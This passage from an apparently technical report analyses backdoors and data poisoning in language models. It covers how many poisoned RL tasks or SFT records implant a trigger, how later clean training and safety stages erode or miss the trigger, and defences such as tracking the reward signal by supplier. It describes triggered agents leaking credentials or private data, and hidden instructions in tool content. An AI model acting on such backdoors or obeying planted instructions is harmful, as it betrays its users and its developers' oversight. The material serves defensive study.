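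In tests on Qwen2.5-3B with 200 poisoned items for each method, the SFT backdoor had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than the RL backdoor on requests like those in training (78.8% versus 68.9%), but a lower one on two unfamiliar benchmarks of harmful agent tasks and harmful code (38.9% versus 81.9%). SFT also lowered the model's average score on general benchmarks from 45.6 to 42.7, while RL lowered it only to 45.5, so a developer who checks for lost capability would be more likely to notice the SFT backdoor.

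Guo and colleagues tried four defences. RPO appends a suffix to the prompt that is optimised to make the model refuse, and Self-Reminder appends a plain instruction to behave safely. CleanGen compares the model's output with that of a second model and replaces suspicious words. CROW fine-tunes the model briefly on 100 clean examples to make its internal states more consistent.

| Defence | ASR of RL backdoor (200 tasks) | ASR of SFT backdoor (200 examples) |
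|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 78.8% |
| RPO | 61.5% | 77.5% |
| Self-Reminder | 56.5% | 68.0% |
| CleanGen | 57.0% | 28.5% |
| CROW | 61.0% | 23.5% |

CleanGen and CROW, the two defences designed for backdoors, removed most of the SFT backdoor but little of the RL one. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because RL changes how the model decides what to do, whereas SFT teaches a shallow association between a trigger and a response. That is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. None of the four defences resembles a further stage of post-training.

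According to the paper, the poisoned tasks need long instructions in the prompt, which makes them easier to find than an SFT backdoor, which can use a short trigger. The paper demonstrates only one behaviour, general compliance with harmful requests, and describes the method as currently impractical for tasks such as sentiment analysis. The count of 200 was therefore enough for one behaviour that the models already showed occasionally. Nobody has published a comparable number for a subtler behaviour, such as inserting a particular flaw into code.

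### How much of the signal the poison supplies

Take a GRPO batch of 256 tasks, of which 5 are poisoned, which is 2% and about what Guo and colleagues had in their coding runs. Suppose that 60% of the clean groups are unanimous, because the model solved the task every time or failed every time. Of the 251 clean groups, about 100 remain active. If all five poisoned groups have mixed rewards, their share of the active groups is

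$$\frac{5}{5 + 0.4 \times 251} = \frac{5}{105.4} \approx 4.7\%.$$

The poison supplies 4.7% of the groups that teach the model anything, more than twice its share of the tasks.

That result assumes that every poisoned group is active and that all active groups influence training equally. The 60% is only an example, since the rate depends on how hard the tasks are for the model. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, a 2026 analysis of GRPO and two variants, gives the probability of a unanimous group as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is now the chance that an attempt succeeds. With eight attempts per group, less than 1% of groups are unanimous when the model solves a task half the time, but about 61% are unanimous when it succeeds 94% of the time.

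The same analysis shows how hard an active group pushes. If $k$ of the $G$ attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, a GRPO step on that task equals the standard deviation of the rewards,

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

times a term for how the successful attempts differ from the failed ones. An evenly split group therefore pushes harder than one with a single success. If a developer leaves out the division by the standard deviation, as Cursor and the Allen Institute do, simple algebra gives $\sigma^2$ in place of $\sigma$, and lopsided groups lose further weight. The table applies this to the same batch, treating the other term as equal across groups.

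| Assumption about the batch | Poison's share of the signal, with division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| All active groups equally split | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| One success in eight in poisoned groups, four in eight in active clean groups | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Four successes in eight in poisoned groups, one in eight in active clean groups | 7.0% | 10.2% |
| Only 34% of poisoned groups active, all active groups equally split | 1.6% | 1.6% |
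| Only 0.8% of poisoned groups active, all active groups equally split | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The last two rows use the earlier figures for behaviours with probabilities of 5% and 0.1%, and assume that a poisoned task gives reward only when the behaviour appears. So poisoned tasks that make up 2% of the total can supply anywhere from almost none of the reward signal to a tenth of it.

The poisoned tasks' share of the reward signal also changes during training. As the model masters the clean tasks, more of their groups contain only successes and stop contributing, so the poisoned tasks supply more of the remaining signal. This ends when the unwanted behaviour becomes so common that the poisoned groups are unanimous too. Guo and colleagues saw signs of this when the spread of rewards on their poisoned tasks fell as harmful answers became more frequent.

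### Why developers should track the signal by supplier

The number of tasks a developer buys from each vendor is a poor measure of that vendor's influence on the model. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counts how often each prompt contributed to an update in RL runs with eight attempts per prompt. Easy prompts contributed 5.26 times per run on average, and prompts that the model failed to learn contributed 2.14 times. Two vendors that sell equal numbers of tasks could differ in influence by a similar factor. The difference may be greater in runs that mix several kinds of work, because earlier research cited in *EP-GRPO* (2026) found that the share of groups of attempts that produce no gradient varies drastically between kinds of task.

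Developers can estimate each supplier's share of the reward signal from data they already generate. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines the fraction of prompts whose rewards vary within the group, to show where GRPO has something to learn from. Computing that fraction for each supplier would show whose tasks are active. Dividing the sum of $\sigma$ over a supplier's groups by the total for the run would give a rough figure for that supplier's share of the signal. It is rough because it ignores the content of the attempts and details such as how the loss treats long responses.

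A vendor's share of the reward signal doesn't show whether its tasks contain poison, because the tasks that buyers want, those the model solves only sometimes, have a high share by design. It still helps the developer decide where to look. A vendor with 3% of the tasks and 12% of the signal deserves a closer audit than its task count would suggest. If a vendor later turns out to have been compromised, the developer can also use the record to see how much that vendor contributed to each update, including those just before the released checkpoint.

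### When the trainer discards groups without a gradient

Many training systems discard groups in which every attempt gets the same reward, because these groups waste computation. The usual method is dynamic sampling. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as generating attempts for more tasks than needed, discarding the groups with uniform rewards and training on the rest.

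In the example, this leaves the poison's share of the signal at 4.7%, because the discarded groups contributed nothing to it. But if the system refills the batch to 256 active groups, about 12 of the groups in each update will be poisoned instead of 5. If the developer trains for a fixed number of passes through the data, the model trains on the same poisoned groups in fewer updates. If training runs for a fixed number of updates instead, the model goes through the data about 2.4 times as fast and trains on about 2.4 times as many poisoned groups.

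Discarding groups of attempts can also work against the attacker. If the behaviour is so rare that every attempt at a poisoned task fails, the system discards that group along with the clean failures. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* mentions another approach, periodically pruning tasks that look trivial or impossible during training, which would remove such a poisoned task until the next review. Before generating any attempts, the paper's own method, like the one in *Where Groups Split* (2026), predicts which tasks are likely to give mixed results. Such a predictor would tend to skip a poisoned task while the behaviour is very rare and favour it once the behaviour appears occasionally, though neither paper tests this on poisoned data.

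Some newer methods instead give unanimous groups a signal. RL-ZVP, which *EP-GRPO* describes, bases this signal on how uncertain the model was about each token. If this made all 256 groups in the example count equally, the poison's share would fall back to 2%. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation does not give unanimous groups a signal, because identical rewards still produce zero advantage, as *Where Groups Split* points out.

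### What game-playing agents add

Researchers studied backdoors in RL for years before RL became a common way to train language models, mostly in agents that play video games or drive simulated cars. They found that an attack's success can be only loosely related to the share of training that is poisoned.

*Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) studies a supply-chain attack with a clear parallel to bought environments. A developer trains a game-playing agent against an opponent supplied by someone else and built to encourage bad behaviour. The attacker can't change the agent's rewards or observations and acts only through legal moves in the game. In the main tests, the opponent began a trigger sequence with a probability of 3%, and the attack's success rate ranged from 31.4% to 91.3%, depending on the game, the learning algorithm and the network. Networks with a longer memory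 were consistently easier to compromise. In one version of Pong, raising the trigger probability from 1% to 3% made almost no difference to the success rate (33.4% against 34.4%), but at 5% it was 55.4%. In a different game, further training against normal opponents reduced the success rate only from 83.2% to 69.5%.

An attacker who controls the rewards needs far less poison. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) assumes an attacker inside the training system who can alter observations and rewards after each episode. The attack succeeded 100% of the time in all six environments tested, including a driving simulator and a stock-trading task, with poisoning rates that could fall below 0.05% of time steps. Two older attacks that set poisoned rewards to fixed values did worse. On a highway-merging task, they succeeded 57.2% and 0.2% of the time.

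So control over the reward mattered more than the share of poisoned steps. This finding applies only partly to language models. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that their method can require very large changes to the reward, which a verifier that returns only 0 or 1 can't make. GRPO also compares each reward with the rest of its group, so in a group of eight, no attempt can have an advantage above 2.65, even if the verifier has been tampered with. A compromised verifier could still affect many tasks at once, which would raise the number of poisoned items.

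### Count or share at frontier scale?

No published experiment varies the amount of poison in an RL run as large as those of leading developers. Smaller experiments suggest that the number of poisoned items matters more than their share. This makes sense for backdoors because clean tasks don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it. Adding clean tasks therefore lowers the poison's share of the data without weakening the backdoor much.

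Batch size is a reason for doubt. In the simplest approximation, with small steps and plain gradient descent, each active poisoned group moves the weights by an amount proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. With $m$ such groups, learning rate $\eta$ and batch size $B$, the total push is proportional to

$$\frac{m\,\eta}{B}.$$

If a developer adds clean tasks and keeps $\eta$ and $B$ the same, the total push from the poisoned tasks stays the same, so their number determines the effect, not their share. If the developer grows both the dataset and the batches tenfold, the push from the same 200 tasks falls to a tenth, as does their share. A higher learning rate can make up for this, and developers often raise it along with the batch size. Guo and colleagues list a single batch size of 256, and Souly and colleagues kept the batch size fixed in their fine-tuning experiments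 while the datasets grew, so neither set of results shows what happens when batches grow too, as they may well do at frontier scale.

The effect of model size is also uncertain. Souly and colleagues found that larger models needed no more poison than small ones. In the table from Guo and colleagues, the larger Qwen models are slightly less susceptible, with the rate on mathematics falling from 74.4% at 3 billion parameters to 64.3% at 14 billion. The table covers only three Qwen models, which is too few to establish a trend, and frontier models are far larger than any of them. Better safety training in frontier models would also lower the starting probability of harmful behaviours, so fewer poisoned groups would be active.

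For a broad disposition with no trigger, share probably matters more. If one vendor's test suites accept careless patches and other vendors' reject them, the model meets similar situations in both, and the clean tasks penalise what the poisoned ones reward. The outcome should depend on how much reward signal each set of tasks supplies. The experiments discussed here all used triggers, so this remains a prediction.

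For triggered backdoors, it is safer to assume that success depends on the number of poisoned tasks rather than their share of the data. Guo and colleagues needed only 200. At the prices Barber and Denain report, that many tasks would cost between $40,000 and $400,000, which is within the value of many vendors' quarterly contracts with a single lab. In a stage with 100,000 tasks, a rule limiting each supplier to 1% would still let one supplier provide 1,000, five times as many as the attack needed.

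## What later clean training does to an implanted behaviour

Even if 200 poisoned tasks are enough to implant a backdoor, the developer may train the model much more before releasing it. Most of that later training is meant to improve capability, for example with more repository-repair tasks or mathematics problems. The trigger doesn't appear in it, so it never penalises the backdoor directly. It can still damage the backdoor by accident, because clean examples change the weights the backdoor depends on.

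### What one clean update does

To describe this damage, Zhan and colleagues measure a backdoor's strength with a loss, which is lower when the backdoor is stronger:

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x_\delta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x_\delta$ is an input containing the trigger and $a^*$ is the unwanted action. The loss is an average over many triggered inputs. A clean SFT update moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_{\text{cl}}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_{\text{cl}}$ is the gradient of the clean training loss. If the update is small, the backdoor loss afterwards is roughly

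$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta \, g_{\text{bd}} \cdot g_{\text{cl}}$$

where $g_{\text{bd}}$ is the gradient of the backdoor loss. Each gradient points in the direction in which its own loss rises fastest. When the dot product is negative, an update that improves the model on clean data raises the backdoor loss, so the backdoor erodes. When it is positive, the same update strengthens the backdoor.

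Take a model with only two weights, a learning rate of 0.1 and a single triggered input with a backdoor loss of 0.2, which means that the model takes the unwanted action with probability $e^{-0.2} \approx 82\%$. Let $g_{\text{bd}} = (2, -1)$. The effect of one clean update then depends on which clean batch comes next:

| Clean gradient | Dot product | Backdoor loss after the update | Probability of the unwanted action |
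|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 1) | −2 | 0.4 | 67% |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 0.2 | 82% |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |

Real models have billions of weights, and Zhan and colleagues used a learning rate 2,000 times smaller than the one in this example, so a single update does very little. Just after implanting a backdoor, they measured a scaled version of the dot product on clean coding data, and it was negative for all three of their models. The formula therefore predicted that clean SFT would erode the backdoors, which it did.

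The formula is a poor guide to a whole training run, though, because both gradients change after each of the run's thousands of updates. It also ignores curvature, which matters most for a thoroughly trained backdoor. Near the bottom of the backdoor loss, $g_{\text{bd}}$ is close to zero, so the formula predicts almost no change whatever the clean data are. The next term in the expansion is $\tfrac{1}{2} d^\top H d$, where $d$ is the total change in the weights and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the backdoor loss. If the curvature along the direction of movement is 4, moving a distance of 0.1 adds 0.02 to the loss, and moving ten times as far adds 2. A backdoor that started near 100% would fall to about 98% after the shorter move and 14% after the longer one.

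Some evidence suggests that the curvature of the backdoor loss explains much of the erosion. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, found that ordinary poisoned SFT often leaves a model in a sharp, narrow region of low backdoor loss, so even a modest change in the weights removes the backdoor. Their models had at most 1.7 billion parameters.

The attack success rate (ASR) doesn't track the loss closely. If a tester always takes the model's most likely output, the ASR can stay at 100% while the loss rises, then drop quickly once another output becomes more likely. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the ASR moved up and down during clean supervised fine-tuning instead of falling steadily.

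For RL, the clean gradient has a different source. In GRPO without its refinements, it is

$$g_{\text{RL}} = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

for a group of $G$ attempts $y_i$ with advantages $A_i$. One could put this into the erosion formula for a single update, but it depends on what the model happens to try, and it is zero whenever all the attempts earn the same reward. A measurement on SFT data before training therefore says little about what RL will do, and Zhan and colleagues don't claim that their approximation predicts it.

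### An inherited backdoor in a coding agent

In their main experiment, Zhan and colleagues follow a backdoor through a pipeline much like those real developers use for coding agents. An attacker supplies the starting model, which leaks credentials when the trigger appears in material it reads. The developer, unaware of the backdoor, trains the model on clean coding work in two stages. The SFT stage has 3,000 updates on 5,000 records of successfully solved tasks, or nearly five passes through the data. The RL stage has 150 GRPO steps on 1,600 tasks, with full reward for resolving the issue and partial reward for a patch that resembles the correct one.

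The models had 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. In the main test, the trigger appeared at a random point in the agent's session, and the ASR was 100% before the developer's training began. Zhan and colleagues also tested the trigger at the earliest possible point and reported results from an earlier version of the experiment, in which the data for implanting, training and testing partly overlapped.

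| Data for each step | Position of trigger | Model | ASR after clean SFT | ASR after clean RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks | Random | 3B | 8% | 7% |
| Separate tasks | Random | 7B | 20% | 20% |
| Separate tasks | Random | 30B | 7% | 8% |
| Separate tasks | Earliest | 3B | 0% | 0% |
| Separate tasks | Earliest | 7B | 2% | 2% |
| Separate tasks | Earliest | 30B | 6% | 12% |
| Some overlap | Random | 3B | 49% | 55% |
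| Some overlap | Random | 7B | 40% | 44% |
| Some overlap | Earliest | 7B | 51% | 70% |

SFT caused nearly all the erosion. RL raised the ASR in five of the nine comparisons and lowered it in one, by a single percentage point.

Each figure comes from 100 triggered sessions, with one continuation per session, so one percentage point is one session. A measured ASR of 7% is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%. The rise from 6% to 12% in the 30B model could easily be noise. The choice of test sessions probably doesn't explain the rise from 51% to 70%, but that rise comes from the version with overlapping data. Zhan and colleagues say it is not settled what caused these increases or whether they would recur.

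The RL stage was much gentler than the SFT stage, which may explain why the backdoors survived it, so the table doesn't establish that RL as a method preserves them. The RL stage had a twentieth as many updates and a hundredth of the peak learning rate. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives a crude measure of how far a stage can move the weights, and by that measure the SFT stage was at least 2,000 times as large. The 3B model trained on only eight tasks per RL step, too few to cover every task once.

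RL also improved these models' coding only slightly, if at all. On a benchmark of 300 coding tasks, the 7B model solved 20 after SFT and 27 after RL, while the 3B model stayed at 20 and the 30B model got slightly worse. Training that barely changes what a model can do may well leave a backdoor intact. The 30B result has a further weakness, because implanting the backdoor had already cut that model's score from 101 solved tasks to 20. A developer who tested such a model before adopting it would probably have rejected it.

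More clean SFT helped, but the choice of data seems to have mattered more than the number of updates. Zhan and colleagues continued the 7B run for another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records, which lowered the ASR only from 20% to 17%. They then tried two continuations from a checkpoint near the end of that run. The ASR was still 16% after 800 updates on the same records, but it fell to 2% after 3,100 updates on 4,871 records the model hadn't seen. The comparison is imperfect because the new records came from failed attempts and that run was longer. Zhan and colleagues also didn't check whether training on failed attempts made the model worse at its job. Still, the result is a reason not to treat repeated passes through one dataset, such as those in OLMo 3's extended RL run, as equivalent to training on new clean data.

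These survival rates are for an attacker who does nothing to help the backdoor survive later training. An attacker who prepares the released model for that training can do much better. On the 7B model, Zhan and colleagues raised the ASR after both stages from 20% to 76% this way. The experiments cover one kind of agent and one fixed malicious action, and they assume the attacker knows the developer will build a coding agent.

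### Backdoors that clean SFT barely touches

Clean SFT had far less effect in experiments by Boisvert and colleagues. They trained agents for the benchmarks τ-Bench, where an agent handles customer requests by calling tools, and WebArena, where it operates websites. In most of their tests, the implanted behaviour was to send a user's private information to an outside server. They considered three ways an attacker could implant the behaviour in the model.

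The attacker supplies some of the recorded sessions that the developer uses for supervised fine-tuning. On τ-Bench, poisoning 100 of about 4,000 records gave an attack success rate of 97%.

An attacker can release a model that already has the backdoor, which the developer then trains further on clean data. Zhan and colleagues studied this situation too.

**A poisoned collection environment** is the route described earlier, in which a smaller "student" model learns from sessions that a stronger "teacher" model recorded. The attacker needs access only to some of the content the teacher sees, such as a web page or a tool's reply, and not to the dataset itself. Hidden instructions in that content can lead the teacher to misbehave.

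The third route worked nearly as well as direct access. On τ-Bench, about 200 of 4,000 records contained the unwanted action, and the student's ASR was 100%. On WebArena, 1,242 of about 54,000 records contained it, and the ASR was 92%, even though two other models had filtered the sessions for quality. Many models follow hidden instructions without being trained to, so Boisvert and colleagues also showed the same instructions to the student before it had trained on the poisoned records. It followed them 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena, so SFT had turned an occasional weakness into a reliable one. The poison entered through an environment, but the student learned the behaviour through SFT.

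Boisvert and colleagues tested whether backdoors survive further training on clean data only. On τ-Bench, they used up to 5,000 examples, nearly all of them general tool-use records from another source, and the attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 90%. On WebArena, they used a clean copy of the same dataset they had poisoned, which should be a strong test, and the ASR stayed at 100%.

It isn't clear why these backdoors lasted when those of Zhan and colleagues shrank to between 7% and 20%. The share of poisoned data alone can't explain the gap. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the data on WebArena and half on τ-Bench, but Zhan and colleagues also used a large share, with one clean counterpart for every poisoned example. The tests differ too. Boisvert and colleagues count a success if the agent takes the unwanted action at any time during a task, whereas Zhan and colleagues look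 at one continuation, which gives the model fewer opportunities. No one has run both backdoors through the same clean training, so a developer can't assume that a stage of clean SFT will remove most of an inherited backdoor.

The two groups agree about the effect of later clean RL on a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model with a backdoor from poisoned SFT and trained it with GRPO on 200 clean customer-service tasks. The model received a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise.

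| Stage | Tasks completed | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned SFT | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| After one pass of GRPO | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| After two passes | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| After three passes | 45.3% | 99.6% |

This result answers one objection to the coding experiment, because here RL clearly changed the model, raising task completion by about ten points. However, the ASR was so close to 100% that it would hide a moderate weakening of the backdoor. A loss would have been easier to see in the coding experiment, where the backdoors with the highest rates started RL at 40% to 51%. Neither result is decisive alone, but they have different weaknesses and support the same conclusion.

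### RL removes behaviour that costs it reward

Boisvert and colleagues attribute their result to the reward. If an agent can leak data and still finish the task, a reward for finishing gives it no reason to stop leaking. This explanation is correct but incomplete, because the trigger never appeared during RL in their experiment. The model presumably never leaked anything during that training, so even a penalty for leaking would never have applied.

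When a bad habit appears in the model's attempts and lowers its reward, RL can remove it thoroughly. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to school mathematics problems, after inserting errors into 10% to 100% of the solutions. They tried 361 versions of the data, varying the type and position of the errors. SFT on correct solutions gave an accuracy of 43.6%, while SFT on fully corrupted ones gave an average of 13.8%. After GRPO on the correct problems, accuracy rose to about 60% at every level of corruption. The largest gap between a model trained on corrupted solutions and the one trained on correct solutions fell from 43.6 points before RL to 1.8 points after it.

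Arithmetic errors show up on ordinary problems and usually lead to wrong answers, so GRPO gives the attempts containing them a negative advantage and makes them less likely. A backdoor shows up only on its trigger. If clean training never includes that trigger, no attempts show the backdoor and there is no gradient against it. Clean RL can also strengthen an implanted behaviour, as it did with Zhang's SFT-implanted habit of consulting an outside tool, because the habit helped to earn reward.

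To predict how a later RL stage will affect an unwanted behaviour, a developer should therefore ask whether the behaviour will appear in the model's attempts and, if so, whether it will be rewarded. Later environments with stricter tests would probably partly correct a careless coding style learned from a sloppy verifier, but a backdoor with a rare trigger would remain uncorrected however many steps follow. The case against late placement rests partly on the premise that clean training weakens behaviour it doesn't reward. For such a backdoor, that premise holds for some SFT stages but has little support for RL.

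Research on ordinary forgetting helps explain why RL does so little damage to what a model has already learned. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that when models learned a new task equally well by SFT and by RL, the RL models kept far more of their earlier abilities. The paper also found that the amount of forgetting depends on how far the model's output probabilities on the new task have moved from their starting values, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. RL learns from the model's own attempts, so it tends towards the solutions closest to the original model. SFT trains the model on examples from another source, which may be very different from what the model would have produced. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that SFT causes more forgetting than RL across several tasks and models.

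*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses a simple model of classification to show mathematically that SFT can disturb old answers even when every example is correct, because SFT also fits the style of the examples, which RL has no reason to do. This mathematical model produces a single token, so it only illustrates how the difference could arise. All this work measures useful capabilities. It seems reasonable to expect RL to preserve a backdoor for the same reasons, since a backdoor is also learned earlier, but these papers don't test that.

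### A behaviour that seems to have gone may return

So far "erosion" has meant that a behaviour appears less often, which can happen while most of what the model learned is still there. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes how, during SFT on a narrow set of data, a model's outputs adapt quickly while its internal representations drift slowly, mostly through accumulated noise. After the outputs adapt and before the representations have drifted far, the model no longer shows the old behaviour but could still produce it under other conditions. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) cites earlier, broadly consistent research in which fine-tuning often modified a model's existing mechanisms without replacing them.

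In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) studied leaked test questions by continuing the pretraining of four small models (0.5 to 4 billion parameters) on 25 billion tokens. For one copy of each model, they mixed five copies each of a mathematics test set and a programming test set into the first 2 billion tokens. The contaminated copies scored much better than the clean ones at first, but after more than 23 billion clean tokens the two scored about the same, so anyone testing them then would have concluded that the leak no longer mattered.

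Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both copies on clean problems of the same type, using SFT in one experiment and GRPO in another. The gap returned, with the contaminated copy ahead by more than 2 points in nearly all cases and by about 4 at most. SFT usually reopened the gap further than GRPO did. After SFT, the contaminated models did better only on the leaked tests, as one would expect from memorised answers, but after GRPO they also did somewhat better on similar tests that hadn't leaked. The two methods had roughly equal numbers of updates, so this comparison between them is fairer than the one in the coding experiment. However, the gaps are small, and the error bars don't include the variation between training runs.

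Unlike a backdoor, a leaked answer helps with the task that later training teaches, so the training can bring it back. The closest parallel among implanted behaviours is a habit that increases the reward in a later environment. For a backdoor that helps with nothing, the study shows only that a gap of zero at one checkpoint doesn't prove the information is gone.

Clean training can also bring out a backdoor by teaching the model something it needs to express it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, and all later training was clean. Right after pretraining, the model seldom ran the attacker's commands on the user's machine, because it hadn't learned the conversation format in which it would later work as an agent. Clean SFT taught it the format, and the backdoor emerged. The table shows the share of about 1,000 triggered prompts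 on which the 4-billion-parameter model ran the commands at least once in 32 attempts.

| Kind of trigger | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurs naturally in users' requests | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string that the attacker must insert | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

DPO and GRPO changed these rates very little, even though the DPO stage used harmlessness data. Allowing 32 attempts makes a backdoor look more durable than a single attempt would. If all prompts were alike, 92.7% over 32 attempts would correspond to about 8% per attempt, and 10.5% to about 0.3%. The true per-attempt averages are higher because prompts differ. But for an agent that meets the trigger many times a day, the 32-attempt rates may be more relevant.

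In the pretraining study, larger models kept more of the backdoor. With the naturally occurring trigger, the rate after GRPO was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The coding experiment did not show this trend, and its 7B model kept more of the backdoor than its 30B model. The pretraining study is better evidence on this point because it varied only size within one family of models, but even its largest model is small.

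It also gives an idea of how much the results vary by chance. The 10.5% in the table is an average over three training runs that differed only in their random seed. One run ended at 20.0%, so the other two must have averaged about 6%. Zhan and colleagues report only one run for most of their settings, so differences of a few points between their models could be due to chance.

### Does a behaviour learned through RL last longer?

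Every experiment on language-model backdoors described in this section used SFT or pretraining to implant the behaviour, which is the main gap in the evidence. A behaviour learned through reward in a poisoned RL environment may be stored differently in the weights. Guo and colleagues used RL to implant a backdoor in their 200-task attack, but they did not follow it with ordinary training.

Research on forgetting shows that RL, when it is the later stage, preserves what a model learned before, but this doesn't mean that behaviour learned during RL will survive later training. A stage that makes small changes to the weights preserves earlier behaviour, but those changes might be easier to overwrite.

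*Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found that SFT changed the weights much more than RL did in every layer, and it proposes that a later SFT stage overwrites what RL taught. This would explain why developers lose performance when they put SFT after RL. The paper measured the size of the changes, but the overwriting is a hypothesis, and the paper acknowledges that the result might reverse if RL made the larger updates.

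*SRFT* (2025) also found that SFT after RL gave worse results than the usual order, but its explanation suggests a model that is harder to change. After RL, the model's outputs were nearly deterministic, and it had limited capacity to learn more from SFT. If a poisoned environment made an unwanted action nearly certain in this way, the action might be hard to remove with later SFT. Both papers studied reasoning performance, so neither directly shows what would happen to a backdoor.

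He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They deliberately taught models to misbehave, then used either SFT or GRPO to train good behaviour, and measured how well the good behaviour survived further SFT. The same logic applies to a backdoor, except that the implanted behaviour is unwanted.

One of He and colleagues' models, with 20 billion parameters, cheated on multiple-choice questions by following a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Before correction, the hint flipped 70.3% of the answers that the model otherwise got right. SFT cut this to 5.9% and GRPO to 6.6%. After further SFT on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, the rate rose to 11.1% for the SFT-corrected model and 12.4% for the GRPO-corrected model, a gap smaller than the spread of more than 2 points between runs. The rates were also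 similar, at 35.5% and 36.3%, after the corrected models were fine-tuned on 2,000 examples of cheating.

The results were different for a broader kind of misbehaviour. He and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, which led it to give harmful answers to all sorts of questions, and then corrected it with general safety data, using either SFT or GRPO. After they trained it on another 18,000 examples of insecure code, harmful answers rose from 3.8% to 14.8% in the SFT-corrected model, but only from 3.2% to 6.3% in the GRPO-corrected one. This is the best evidence that behaviour trained by RL can last longer. However, the GRPO model had first gone through a short round of SFT, so the advantage comes from SFT and GRPO together. The later data also taught the misbehaviour directly, which ordinary clean training wouldn't do. Clean reasoning data made hardly any difference to this model, whichever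 method had corrected it.

Two smaller pieces of evidence suggest that RL-trained behaviour survives later clean training better than SFT-trained behaviour. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that later harmless SFT can erase a trained behaviour, but that the behaviour survived better when the original training had included some of the model's own outputs. RL trains on the model's own outputs, so the same may apply, but this is a guess because the paper limits its claims to SFT. One defence that Guo and colleagues tried, brief fine-tuning on 100 clean examples, removed most of an SFT backdoor but little of an RL one, although this is far less training than a normal stage.

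There is a weak case that a behaviour implanted by RL would outlast one implanted by SFT, at least if the behaviour is broad, but there is no good estimate of how much longer it would last. To settle the question, researchers would need to implant the same behaviour by both methods, bring both models to the same backdoor loss, and then give them identical clean training. Matching the attack success rate (ASR) alone wouldn't be enough, because two backdoors can both succeed on every test input and still differ in how much clean training they can withstand.

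For many developers, the more urgent case is a poisoned environment followed by more RL. SFT after RL lowers performance, so they have a reason to keep RL near the end, as Cursor and the Allen Institute do. They then go without later clean SFT, the kind of training that has eroded backdoors most in experiments. There is even less evidence on RL followed by RL. In the game-playing agents of Liu and colleagues, further training against normal opponents removed only a small part of an RL-implanted backdoor. Together with the results on SFT-implanted backdoors, this suggests that developers shouldn't expect even many clean RL steps after a poisoned environment to remove a backdoor.

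## Whether a late safety stage removes, suppresses or misses the behaviour

The clean training considered so far is meant to make the model more capable, so it weakens a backdoor only by accident. A safety stage trains the model to refuse harmful requests or behave well in risky situations, and this training may be close enough to an implanted behaviour to penalise it directly. If safety stages did this reliably, a developer could put one at the end of the pipeline and worry much less about earlier poisoned environments. In experiments, some safety stages have cut a backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) from over 90% to nearly zero, while others have left it almost unchanged.

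### Three outcomes and the tests that separate them

A safety stage has **removed** a behaviour if no later input or training brings it back. It has **suppressed** the behaviour if it no longer appears in tests but some input or further training can recover it. It has **missed** the behaviour if it never came up in the stage's prompts or the model's attempts, so there was nothing to penalise. A missed behaviour usually continues at about its old rate, although it can still weaken by accident.

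Suppose a poisoned environment has taught a coding model to leave out a security check whenever a trigger appears. Somebody who knows the trigger can measure the attack success rate before and after a later safety stage. If the rate hasn't changed, they can use the training logs to help explain why. If no prompt or attempt involved the behaviour, the stage missed it. If the behaviour came up and lost reward but continued, the stage covered it but failed to change it, which also happens.

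If the ASR has fallen to nearly zero, the tester still has to separate removal from suppression. One way is to vary the input, using other wordings, other tools and cues from the training that implanted the behaviour. Another is to retrain the model. Any model can learn a bad habit from enough examples, so retraining needs a control: a copy that never saw the poison but went through the same safety stage. The tester trains both models on examples of the behaviour and counts how many each needs to reach a given ASR. The saving is

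$$S = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{cleaned}}}{n_{\text{control}}}.$$

If the cleaned model needs 20 examples to relearn the behaviour and the control needs 80 to learn it, the cleaned model needs 75% fewer, which suggests that the safety stage only suppressed the behaviour. A difference near zero is evidence of removal but can't prove it, because an untested input or kind of training might still bring the behaviour back.

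A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't run these tests on a real backdoor. They can instead plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model, put the copy through the safety stage and test the backdoor afterwards. The result applies to a real backdoor only to the extent that the two are alike.

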